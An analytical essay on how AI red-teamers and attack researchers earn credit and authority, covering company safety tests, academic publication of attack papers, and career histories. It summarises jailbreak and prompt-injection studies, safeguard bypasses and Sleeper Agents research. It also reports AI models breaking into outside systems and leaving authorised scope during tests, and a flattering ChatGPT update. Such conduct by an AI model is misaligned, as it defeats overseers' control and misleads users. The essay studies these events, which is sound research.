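In June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 and, for general use, Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. Within days, researchers at Amazon found ways to get past some of the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary and other officials. According to a source close to Anthropic, the administration gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The administration then banned foreigners from using them, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone to comply.

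Amazon's researchers had helped take two models offline, which no breaker inside Anthropic has the formal power to do. Yet independent experts who analysed their report concluded that the researchers had not fully broken the safeguards or got the model to write attack code. Anthropic said the bugs the model had found were minor. Jassy's access to senior officials seems to explain the shutdown better than the severity of the flaw does.

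Anthropic sent Carlini to Washington to argue that the world was better off with Fable released. Willison (2026) noted reports that Graham and Dave Orr, the head of safeguards, would join him at the Commerce Department. Carlini's argument did not necessarily contradict his March memo, because Fable had protections that the earlier model lacked and defenders had had two months to fix their software. Sending a red-team leader to reassure a government shows that the company valued his credibility, but it also had breakers defending a product they were supposed to attack.

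### OpenAI's shorter tests and shelved model

Some cases at OpenAI are less encouraging. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Some testers of its o3 model had less than a week. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

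No finding explained the change in this case. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, which is plausible, though automation could account for some of the reduction. A shorter test weakens the first of the four powers. A veto is also of little use to a tester who has one week if the dangerous behaviour takes two months to find.

Later that month OpenAI overruled its testers on a less dangerous matter, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Managers launched it anyway because statistical tests and trials with users looked good. OpenAI called this the wrong decision and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch. The testers had access to the model and a way to report concerns,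 but they had only an impression to weigh against the builders' test results.

In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

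The company made the decision, but the reports do not identify who inside it had the last word. The researchers' finding is a credible explanation, since internal tests should catch a model that acts without permission. But OpenAI had announced in July that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and a second public incident would have been far more embarrassing than a late launch. The same finding might well have had less effect a year earlier, so it would be a mistake to credit the outcome entirely to the researchers' standing.

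A company can also slow down without a particular finding. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that he called the decision precautionary and said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. The company was also moving dozens of employees from developing new models to security, monitoring and safeguards. The delay was about four times as long as the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Breakers may have made it possible by showing over several months how models misbehave, but the chief executive chose when to act and for how long.

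### Red-teaming as marketing

Critics argue that Anthropic publicises its models' dangers to make the models look powerful and the company responsible. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused it of "a history of scare tactics" after the Mythos announcement. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to the cynics and points out that the company released Fable two months after calling Mythos too dangerous for the public.

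There was a similar argument before Mythos. Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department official, told Goldman that companies that emphasise safety can help shape the rules and win access to the most valuable government work. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused Amodei of using fear to get regulations that would hurt Anthropic's rivals. Amodei called this "an outrageous lie".

Clark's reply was less defensive. He said that the team's main purpose was to produce insights about safety, and that publishing them would encourage other people to work on the same risks. But he expected the work to lead eventually to a much larger market for AI, and he did not deny that the company would benefit.

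Clark is probably right that the two motives can coexist. A marketing department might invent a dramatic warning, but it would be less likely to want to withhold the product from most of the people who would pay for it. The real bugs in OpenBSD, Linux and Firefox also make it hard to dismiss Mythos as an advertisement. The two-month gap between Mythos and Fable is weak evidence of insincerity, because the company added safeguards in between.

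The criticism is more convincing when applied to which findings get attention. Reporting that Claude can outperform many human hackers reveals a danger but also advertises Claude, while reporting that a safeguard fails to protect a user in distress has no such benefit. If a company judges its red team partly by publicity, research that makes its models look capable could draw staff and computing power away from research that exposes failed safeguards. Keane Lucas's talk for the team at DEF CON in 2025 did include some of Claude's failures, such as inventing the secret codes it was supposed to steal, but those were funny rather than damaging.

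Commercial value can raise breakers' status, too. A team that wins the trust of governments and large customers will be harder to cut than one that only delays launches, but it would still be in a weak position if its findings threatened revenue. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Goldman in 2025 that the real test was whether the company would put its business interests second when its policy team raised a legitimate concern. The Mythos decision partly met that test, but the test would be harder if a rival were already selling a similar model to everybody.

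### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators in the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators would work for outside organisations but could follow a model's development from inside the company, instead of receiving a nearly finished version shortly before launch.

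These pledges mainly concern access, one of the four powers. Neither company is reported to have offered the evaluators the power to delay or veto a release. The evaluators' right to report could still be stronger than an employee's if they can publish without the company's permission, because executives would then have to consider how a decision would look if the evaluators publicly disagreed with it. If the company can edit their reports or end the arrangement after an unwelcome one, the evaluators will be little more independent than its own staff.

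Preparing to give outsiders access can expose gaps in a lab's own checks before the outsiders find anything. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 records, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations' systems during cyber tests. A month later, while assembling records to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, its staff discovered a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

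The same incidents give companies a reason to be careful about which outsiders they give access to their models. All four happened in tests that one outside partner had built, where a mistake left the models connected to the internet. A company could reasonably limit what outsiders may run on its most dangerous models. It could also use security as an excuse to keep them from seeing embarrassing evidence, and an evaluator with no right of appeal would have trouble proving it.

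Amodei went further in his November essay, calling for laws that require rigorous testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Such a law could give outside breakers real power to delay a release if a company had to pass the tests first. Evaluators have long argued that some outside constraint is needed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Mint in 2024 that without hard constraints, a company can easily talk itself into cutting tests short to keep up with competitors.

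## Publications, prizes and academic posts: how universities credit attack work

Breakers at universities depend on reviewers to accept their papers, colleagues to cite their work and departments to hire them. In machine learning, the papers that matter most for a career appear at a few annual conferences, especially NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Security researchers have their own conferences, such as USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

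Separate acceptance rates for attack and defence papers don't seem to be available for any of these conferences. Comparing them would be the obvious way to find out whether attack papers earn as much credit as defence papers. The closest substitute is a count of how many papers of each kind are cited in surveys of the field.

### Counting attack and defence papers

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, took 16 surveys from leading security conferences and sorted the works they cited by main contribution. The surveys cited 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The gap was much wider among cited papers from security conferences (189 attack, 90 defence) than among those from AI conferences (332 attack, 297 defence).

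Individual conferences differed more. The surveys cited 3.5 attack papers for every defence paper from USENIX Security and 3 for every one from the IEEE Symposium, but slightly more defences than attacks from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They cited far more attacks than defences from computer vision conferences. The ratio for one of these, ECCV, was 17 to 1, which probably means they cited only a handful of its defence papers.

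Zhang concludes that the field rewards attacks too much compared with defences. The counts are consistent with that, but they depend on the choice of surveys and on how work is labelled. The five surveys with the highest share of attacks were each about a particular kind of attack, and one of them cited 34 attack papers for every defence paper. Zhang classifies tools that block facial recognition as attacks because they defeat a system, but people who use them to protect their own photographs would probably call them defences.

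A larger problem is that the number of published papers doesn't show how hard it was to publish them. Suppose a conference receives 300 attack papers and 100 defence papers and accepts a fifth of each. It publishes 60 attacks and 20 defences, a ratio of three to one, without favouring either. If it had received 600 attack papers and accepted a tenth of them, the ratio would be the same, even though attack papers would have been half as likely as defence papers to be accepted.

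A better study would start with a random sample of accepted and rejected submissions to ICLR, which makes both public. Two people who did not know the outcomes would label each paper as attack, defence or neither. The study would then compare papers on the same topic from the same year, ideally by authors with similar reputations. If the true acceptance rates were 25% and 35%, it would need about 330 papers of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Nicholas Carlini, 2020) put the number of defences submitted to each recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS at 50 to 100. At that rate, collecting 330 defences would take four to seven years of ICLR submissions. Even then, a gap could mean either that reviewers preferred one type of paper or that those papers were better.

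Attack papers may be easier to publish for several reasons. Zhang points out that reviewers hold defences to a stricter standard than attacks. They expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model much less useful. Every new model also gives attackers a new target. A university group can demonstrate a flaw in a laboratory, but making a product secure may require engineering that only a company can do. These reasons could lead academics to write attack papers even if nobody thought more highly of the people who wrote them.

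Companies also have little reason to publish their defences, so the literature probably understates how much defensive work takes place. Zhang considers another objection, that the imbalance may not be a problem, since a field that doesn't yet understand its main threats may need more attacks than defences.

### Defences for image classifiers

The history of image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows, illustrates in more detail how academics receive attack work. In 2014, researchers showed that a change too small for people to notice could make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial examples and have proposed many defences against them.

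Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested defences that ICLR had just accepted. According to a talk by Athalye and colleagues, the conference had 13 defence papers that year. The team examined the nine that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of these only made adversarial examples harder for standard search methods to find, without removing them. The team defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the better of them still labelled 47% of the attacked images correctly.

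The paper won one of two Best Paper Awards at ICML 2018. The conference accepted more than 600 papers, according to Synced's *ICML 2018 Announces Best Paper Awards* (2018).

Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested thirteen more defences that ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS had accepted. By then almost everyone who proposed a defence also tried to break it, which hardly anyone had done in 2017. All thirteen still failed, and most gave no protection. Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the builders of every defence before submitting the paper, and all but one team, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

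NeurIPS accepted *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and published its reviews, which were mixed. One reviewer thought the main problem was the significance of the contribution, since earlier papers had already broken many defences and the new attacks used existing techniques. Another, who claimed long experience in security, called the paper important because it exposed the low quality of the defences that conferences were accepting. NeurIPS's final assessment was that the paper "has its value although being not perfect".

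The second paper broke every defence it tested, and more of them than the first, but it was received less well. The most likely reason is that it was less novel. Athalye and colleagues had identified a common flaw and invented ways around it, while Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the necessary tools already existed. If so, reviewers divided credit roughly as the theory section recommends. But the papers had different reviewers, and a single pair of decisions could easily be luck.

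Carlini also tried to explain why conferences accept so many defences that don't work. There are too few qualified reviewers, so some defences go only to people who can't tell whether the testing was adequate. Builders also have little reason to test thoroughly, because someone who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has a negative result that nobody will publish. He added that reviewers tend to reject good papers that claim protection only against a limited attacker.

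This partly conflicts with Zhang's view that reviewers are too strict with defences. Both views could be right if reviewers demand impressive claims but can't check them. They would then accept work from builders who promise too much and reject work from builders who are honest about their defences' limits. A breaker who later exposed the bad defences would be correcting an error the conference had encouraged.

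### Defences for language models

In 2025 some of the same people ran a similar test on language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included Tramèr and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and none of the 12 was robust. The team also held a competition in which more than 500 people took part, and they found successful attacks in every scenario.

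| Study | Defences tested | Fully or partly broken | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | 7 | All the ICLR 2018 defences that made a particular kind of claim |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | 13 | One for each distinct idea, from three conferences |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 | 12 | Recent defences that used a wide range of techniques |

Across the three studies, 32 of 34 defences failed at least partly. This total can't be used to estimate how often defences fail in general, because two of the teams chose their targets to make a point about testing. The 2018 figure is the best guide because that team included every defence that met its criteria, but it covers only one conference in one year.

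The breakers gained some influence over how other people worked. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the 2020 paper with setting a high bar that greatly reduced the number of poor defences receiving attention. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) had already noted that researchers were quickly adopting the practice of testing a defence against attacks designed for it.

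Nasr and colleagues, however, think that language-model defences are tested less well now than image classifiers were a decade ago. Perhaps the breakers persuaded image specialists to test defences carefully, but not the much larger group who later began working on chatbots. Better testing has also not solved the original problem. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet is robust in practice, backed by proof and able to work at scale.

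### Breaking one method or many

How a researcher presents a flaw seems to affect whether the work gets published. Carlini's *List of Publications* includes a short paper from 2016 that broke a defence called defensive distillation. No conference published it. A longer paper with David Wagner broke the same defence using three new attack algorithms, which they hoped others would use to test later defences. It appeared at the IEEE Symposium in 2017 and won Best Student Paper. Since both papers broke the defence, the second presumably won the prize for its new methods.

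Other entries on the list follow a similar pattern. Carlini's attacks on the single defences MagNet, Honeypots and AI-Guardian are all preprints, which researchers post online without review. The paper proposing AI-Guardian had appeared at the IEEE Symposium. ICLR accepted a paper on evading four methods for detecting adversarial examples. The IEEE Symposium accepted one that combined an attack on the privacy scheme InstaHide with a proof about the limits of the whole approach.

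A paper on a privacy technique won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML in 2022. Carlini and two colleagues wrote a note arguing that the paper's experiments had major flaws and that an existing method gave both better accuracy and better privacy. The note is still listed as a preprint on Carlini's publication list.

Carlini may never have submitted some of these notes. A quick warning can do more good than a conference paper that appears a year later, and a well-known researcher, unlike a doctoral student, doesn't need another publication. If a student can get full credit for a break only by adding a new technique or breaking several methods at once, she has good reason not to attack a single flawed method, even if many people use it.

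Paper counts also favour builders. The studies of 2018 and 2020 together broke 20 defences that conferences had accepted, so the builders had 20 conference papers and the breakers had two. The difference in credit was probably smaller than that, because each attack paper probably did more for its authors' reputations than a typical defence paper did. The 2020 team also took only about two months to break all thirteen defences in its study. Even so, a department that simply counted papers would undervalue the breakers.

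### Prizes and citations

Carlini also lists two Distinguished Paper awards from USENIX Security, one in 2021 for an attack that corrupts a model's training data and one in 2023 for a way of auditing privacy guarantees. He lists two Best Paper awards from ICML in 2024, one for an attack that extracted part of a commercial language model and one for a paper that questioned whether a popular approach to privacy should be called private. ICML's list of awards confirms the 2018 prize. The evidence for the others is Carlini's own account, though a false claim about such a public award would be easy to expose.

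These prizes show that attack work can win the highest honours in both machine learning and security, but not how a typical attack paper fares. They all went to papers by one unusually successful researcher and his collaborators. Prizes are also rare, as the two winners at ICML in 2018 were about 0.3% of accepted papers, and that figure leaves out rejected papers.

Two of 100 attack papers might win prizes while the rest go almost unread, and 100 defence papers might win nothing but each attract a steady number of readers. Counting prizes would then make attack papers look more prestigious, although most authors would be better off with a defence paper. A fairer count would cover every prize at several conferences over, say, ten years, and compare attack papers' share of the prizes with their share of accepted papers.

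Citations have the same problem. Paper Digest, a site that ranks papers by citations in research and patents, puts the 2018 attack paper third among all the papers at that year's ICML (*Certificate of Recognition*, 2026). An attack that becomes a standard test can collect citations from every later paper that proposes a defence. But most attacks never become standard tests, and some critiques get far fewer citations than the work they criticise. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, a reply to a well-known paper about why adversarial examples exist, has 2% as many citations as the original.

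### A conference track for refutations

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose that machine learning conferences set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track. It would publish papers that challenge earlier research, link them to the work they criticise, and involve the original authors in the review. They want the track to carry the same prestige as other conference papers. They model it on NeurIPS's datasets and benchmarks track, which the conference created because researchers had too little incentive to publish that kind of work.

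In several reported cases, researchers got little credit for finding a mistake. One found that a new training algorithm had beaten its rival only because the new algorithm's inventors had tuned the rival badly. He posted the finding on Twitter and never wrote a paper, because he thought the field would not value one. Another sent a critique to a journal that explicitly invites such work, and still had to argue hard against reviewers who didn't care about the paper he was criticising. A method called Doc2Vec has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two inventors has publicly said that the other's results could not be reproduced.

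Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because little peer-reviewed evidence exists. Several of them wrote critiques that they use as examples, so they would benefit if such work were rewarded. Their proposal is good evidence that some critics feel under-credited, but weaker evidence that reviewers treat them unfairly.

Conferences sometimes reward refutations. One award-winning paper re-examined more than 16 well-known studies of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and found that many supposed improvements were not real. Conferences also accepted the 2018 and 2020 attack papers into their ordinary programmes. Schaeffer and colleagues argue, however, that such papers are harder to get through review, because many reviewers are indifferent to the earlier work and a few have a connection to it.

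Schaeffer and colleagues also consider the risk that submissions could be petty or hostile, and that refutations could themselves be wrong. For example, a team that reported breaking a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere later found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. Strict review and a right of reply would help, as Schaeffer and colleagues suggest, but they would also make refutations slower and harder to publish.

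A separate track could also lower the status of critical work. Reviewers might start telling critics to submit there instead of to the main track, and hiring committees might treat those papers as second-class even if the conference declares the two tracks equal. The datasets track is a precedent, so it would be useful to study whether people with papers in it have been as successful in getting academic jobs as people with a similar number of main-track papers.

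AI security researchers who attack models are probably better placed to earn credit than the critics Schaeffer and colleagues describe. An attack gives other people something new to use, while a corrected comparison between two training algorithms mostly undermines an earlier result.

### Academic posts

Florian Tramèr was at Stanford University when he led the 2020 study jointly with Carlini and Wieland Brendel. By 2025 he was at ETH Zurich. His career shows that someone with a prominent record of attacks can hold a post at a top university, but it doesn't show that attacks alone would have been enough to get one.

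Tramèr was already building defences before the 2020 study. One was published at ICLR in 2018, but Athalye and colleagues left it out of their tests because it was claimed to resist only attackers without full access to the model. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* credits him and Dan Boneh with a 2019 training strategy that is one of the few defences to keep any advantage under the tougher testing. He and Carlini have since worked on a way to certify that a classifier will resist small changes to an image, and on a method for learning from partly labelled data.

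Some of the others who break defences, like him, have also built methods. Carlini helped develop MixMatch and FixMatch, two methods for training classifiers with few labelled examples. Aleksander Mądry of MIT, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, had helped build the defence that held up best in 2018.

These researchers may have built methods as well as attacks because universities expect this before taking a breaker seriously, as the rival hypothesis would predict, or because the skills overlap. Someone who understands why thirteen defences failed should have a better idea of how to design the next one, and an ambitious researcher might want to try. These researchers are also among the most successful in the field, so less famous breakers may have narrower records.

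To separate the explanations, one would need records of faculty appointments in machine learning security over several years, including shortlisted candidates who were not hired. If candidates who had published only attacks did as well as candidates with the same number of papers split between attacks and methods, universities would not be requiring people who find flaws to build methods too. Job advertisements would help show what departments say they want, though a committee may prefer something else once it sees the applicants.

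Departments may credit attack work differently. Attack papers are common at security conferences, so a security group should know how to judge them and may see a strong attack record as normal. In a general machine learning group, a candidate with the same record may compete with people who build new models and training methods, and the hiring committee may include nobody who has tried to break a defence.

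## Career histories: where breakers end up

A collection of familiar names will make breaking look like an excellent career, because people who did well are easier to find. Florian Tramèr, who led a well-known attack paper and went on to a post at ETH Zurich, is much easier to find than someone who wrote a good attack paper in 2019 and now works at a bank. Another familiar name, Ari Herbert-Voss, was OpenAI's first security hire and later co-founded RunSybil, whose AI agents hack into companies' software to look for weaknesses. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI's first security hire* that the company had raised $40 million. We cannot tell from Herbert-Voss's success how many other security specialists started companies that failed.

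A fixed rule for choosing people reduces this problem but can't remove it. A researcher could start with people who wrote attack papers and follow them to their present jobs, or start with people in senior posts and look back at their records. The first method measures how often breakers reach senior posts, while the second measures what share of those posts they hold. Suppose a field has 10 breakers and 90 builders, and one in five of each group reaches a senior post. Breakers have the same chance of promotion as builders, but they hold only 2 of the 20 senior posts. Someone who looked only at the leaders might wrongly conclude that the field was holding breakers back.

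### Six first authors

The forward sample consists of six researchers, each the first author of a well-known paper about a different kind of flaw. Anish Athalye led the 2018 paper on defences for image classifiers. In 2019 Eric Wallace found "triggers", short phrases that push a language model towards a particular answer when added to any input. In 2022 Ethan Perez used one language model to attack another. In 2023 Alexander Wei wrote "Jailbroken", on why safety training fails, and Andy Zou published an automated attack that carried over from one chatbot to others. Evan Hubinger's "Sleeper Agents" (2024) found that standard safety training did not remove deceptive behaviour that had been deliberately trained into models.

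Each person gets one of six codes: senior research authority, leader of a testing group, founder of an outside company, move to method building, academic post, or departure from the field. People who lead research well beyond testing but still work on attacks and defences count under senior research authority. People whose main work is now training models count under move to method building, even if they lead a team.

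| First author | Latest known post | Date of the evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye (2018) | Co-founder of Cleanlab, then researcher at Handshake | January 2026 | Founder of an outside company |
| Wallace (2019) | Co-leader of Alignment Training at OpenAI | August 2025 or later | Move to method building |
| Perez (2022) | Leader of a safety research team at Anthropic | November 2026 | Senior research authority |
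| Wei (2023) | Researcher on reasoning models at OpenAI | June 2026 | Move to method building |
| Zou (2023) | Co-founder and chief technology officer of Gray Swan | April 2025 | Founder of an outside company |
| Hubinger (2024) | Head of Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic | February 2026 | Leader of a testing group |

Only Perez's post has confirmation from late 2026, and the others could have moved since the dates shown.

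Hubinger's career comes closest to what the optimistic hypothesis predicts. In *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, he announced that he was leading a new team, with Carson Denison and Monte MacDiarmid as its first members. Anthropic had given them a mandate to attack its own alignment techniques and show how they could fail. He called "Sleeper Agents" the team's first big project, so the paper and the team seem to have developed together, and it's not clear that one led to the other. In a later talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, he introduced the team's work through the internal review that the company's scaling policy requires. The team therefore has a formal role in the company, but it is still a testing role, which the rival hypothesis also allows.

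Hubinger's earlier work also covered more than attacks. He had worked at OpenAI and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *Evan Hubinger*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, mentions "very theoretical" work on how training might produce a system with goals of its own.

Ethan Perez joined Anthropic as a research scientist in 2022, after a doctorate at New York University, and went on to lead its adversarial robustness team, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*. His current team works on robustness, AI control (using a model safely even if it may be working against its users) and other areas of safety, according to MATS's *Ethan Perez*. His official title is only "Member of Technical Staff", so job titles are a poor guide to who leads research at Anthropic.

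It is hard to tell what earned Perez the post. He lists automated red-teaming among his achievements, and also the development of constitutional classifiers, which block jailbreaks. He seems to have been leading the robustness team before Anthropic published those classifiers, so they can't explain his first promotion. However, he had built methods as well as found flaws before he joined Anthropic. He had helped develop retrieval-augmented generation, a widely used method that lets a language model look things up before it answers.

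Wallace's case is similar. In 2024 he was an individual contributor working on post-training at OpenAI, and he now co-leads a team there. According to OpenAI's advertisement for a *Researcher, Alignment Training*, the team builds the data, training objectives and tests that give a model lasting habits, such as honesty. Wallace still studies attacks, and his publication list, ML Anthology's *Wallace, Eric*, includes a 2026 paper on the worst that someone could do with a model whose weights are public. If leading a team counted for more than the type of work, he would belong under senior research authority, and the sample would have two such people instead of one.

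Wei made the clearest move away from breaking. In 2025 he led the small OpenAI team whose model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's top school students. The Decoder (2025) reported that his colleague Jerry Tworek called the result a research breakthrough and credited Wei's team. Wei told Scientific American that the team wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics. By June 2026 he was discussing another of OpenAI's mathematical results on the company's podcast, according to *Alex Wei*, a page on the AI news aggregator TraeAI.

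Wei and Wallace helped write another attack paper, published in 2024, about hiding harmful training data from a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, so it would be a stretch to say Wei gave up breaking. But the two attack papers may have been a phase in a career that was always going to be broader.

Athalye and Zou both started companies. Athalye's company, Cleanlab, sold software that finds and fixes errors in data used for AI. Handshake, which supplies human-labelled data to AI labs, bought it in January 2026. TechCrunch's *AI data labeler Handshake buys Cleanlab, an acquisition target of multiple others* describes the purchase as mainly a way to hire nine people, including the three founders. Northcutt (2026), in *Letter from the CEO*, wrote that they would lead Handshake's research on producing data to train the most advanced models. Finding bad data is somewhat like finding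 bad defences, but Cleanlab's customers also paid to have the errors fixed.

Athalye's list of blog posts shows how gradual the change was. It includes a 2017 guide to making adversarial examples, a 2021 post about reversing PhotoDNA (a system for recognising known images of child abuse), and a 2025 data-processing tool. The PhotoDNA post came out the year Cleanlab started.

Zou stayed much closer to his original subject. AI Frontiers' *Andy Zou* describes him as chief technology officer of Gray Swan while he was still a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. The company sells automated attacks, continuous red-teaming, and software that protects AI systems while they run. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* claims a network of more than 23,000 red-teamers. In 2026 the company raised $40 million, the same amount as RunSybil. Investors evidently think companies can make money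 by finding flaws, at least when they also sell protection.

Five of the six people now do at least some building, and even Hubinger's recent work includes software agents that search other models for hidden problems. None of them took charge of a broad research programme because of attack papers alone. That fits the rival hypothesis, which predicts that breakers will rise within red teams or switch to building first. But Perez and Wallace didn't exactly switch, since they were both breaking and building early on. Perhaps employers promote people who can do both because they are more useful than people who can do only one.

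Six people are also too few to estimate rates. None of them left AI, for example, but if one in five people who write attack papers left the field, a random group of six would contain no leavers about 26% of the time, and these six are not a random group. A fair comparison would also need six first authors of equally famous methods papers, because most of them may not lead broad programmes either.

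### The people in charge

The backward sample starts with the chief scientists and the heads of alignment, safety research and red-teaming at the three leading companies. Each person is coded by the main kind of work they did before taking the post.

| Company | Person and post | Earlier record | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alex Beutel, leader of safety research | Responsible machine learning at Google | Building |
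| OpenAI | Josh Achiam, head of mission alignment until early 2026 | Safe methods for reinforcement learning | Building |
| Anthropic | Jared Kaplan, chief science officer | How models improve as they grow | Building |
| Anthropic | Jan Leike, co-leader of alignment science | Learning from human feedback | Building |
| Anthropic | Evan Hubinger, head of stress-testing | Theory and "Sleeper Agents" | Mainly breaking |
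| Anthropic | Logan Graham, head of the Frontier Red Team | Machine learning and government policy | Neither |

The list includes nobody from Google DeepMind and omits OpenAI's chief scientist and head of red-teaming. Adding the missing heads of safety and red-teaming could change the overall pattern considerably, but adding the chief scientists probably would not. Jakub Pachocki, who became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024, had led the development of GPT-4, and Jeff Dean, who became Google's in 2023, had spent decades building the company's computing systems.

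All four people in the table who lead something other than a testing group have a record of building methods. At Google, Beutel helped lead a team whose research contributed to more than 50 product launches. Leike worked on an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback at DeepMind and later worked on ChatGPT. Achiam, who became OpenAI's Chief Futurist in February 2026, writes on his home page, *Just Josh*, that he has mostly worked on safe exploration, the problem of letting a system learn by trial and error without doing damage along the way.

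All four posts went to builders, but this is weak evidence that companies prefer them if few of the candidates were breakers. If a tenth had been breakers and companies had picked at random, builders would have filled all four posts 66% of the time. If half had been breakers, the figure would be 6%. A tenth is more realistic than half, because few people were attacking language models when these leaders began their careers. The pattern may therefore reflect the field ten years ago more than how companies treat breakers now.

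The result also depends on how senior a "head" has to be. Wallace co-leads one of OpenAI's alignment teams and Perez leads a safety team at Anthropic. If the list included leaders one level down, both would be on it, and breakers would look much better represented.

### Nicholas Carlini

Few people at large AI companies have focused on breaking systems as much as Nicholas Carlini. He earned his first degree and his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, finishing in 2018. David Wagner, who supervised him, was also his co-author on several attacks. Carlini writes on his home page that "most of my work develops attacks". In *The Adversarial Mind*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded while he was at Google DeepMind, the host asked whether he had really broken more defences than the rest of the field combined. Carlini thought this was probably true for image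 classifiers, if one counted every paper he had co-written. He explained that he enjoyed the work and tended to get to it before other people did.

His job had changed by then. He appeared on 21 papers in 2024 but considered only about three his own. On many of the others he acted like a professor advising doctoral students, attending weekly meetings, suggesting experiments and helping with the writing. Only two or so of that year's papers were mainly about breaking a particular defence. One of them took him an hour or two, and he regarded it as engineering more than new science. It seems that a famous breaker can spend most of his time on larger questions, such as what every neural network trained in the usual way reveals about its data.

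Carlini joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, straight after his doctorate and called it a dream job. Google later merged Brain into DeepMind. He left for Anthropic in March 2025 and explained why in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025). He believes that research on security flaws should be open by default, and that scientific papers should be free of publicity and lawyers' hedging. He wrote that DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs and that getting approval to publish had become much harder. He had kept publishing only because he was willing "to just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say".

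So Carlini had enough standing to get around DeepMind's rules but not to change them. A junior researcher could probably have done neither. This is only his side, and he kept the details of his complaints private. He also praised his colleagues and immediate managers. DeepMind may have had good reasons for its caution, such as giving product teams time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. We also don't know whether builders at DeepMind found it any easier to publish.

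He expected breakers to have the advantage at Anthropic. As he understood the company's policy, it would keep its research on training better models secret but publish its safety research, because nobody should compete on safety. A breaker could therefore build a public reputation, while a builder might do excellent work that no outsider reads about. Public credit would then be a misleading measure of how the company ranks the two.

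Carlini had two other options. Several funders were interested in a security non-profit he had partly planned, and he briefly considered applying for a faculty post. Either would have given him more authority over other people's research. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of the most advanced models before their release. He also thought he was better at doing technical work than at advising others. Finally, the move was easy to reverse, because he could leave after two months without harming anyone else if it turned out to be terrible.

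He committed to only a year, after more than twenty hours of conversation with people at the company, from its founders to junior researchers. He admitted that he had received "some special treatment" and did not know whether anyone else would get the same assurances about their research. His terms are therefore poor evidence of how Anthropic treats breakers in general.

Carlini stayed at Anthropic beyond the initial year. In April 2026, Wilson and Gray interviewed him about his work there on finding vulnerabilities with AI (*Feature Interview*, 2026). His title was still Research Scientist (MATS, *Nicholas Carlini*). He had also built software with AI that February, when he set 16 copies of Claude to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler came to 100,000 lines of code and cost about $20,000 in computing charges (TeamDay, *Nicholas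 Carlini*).

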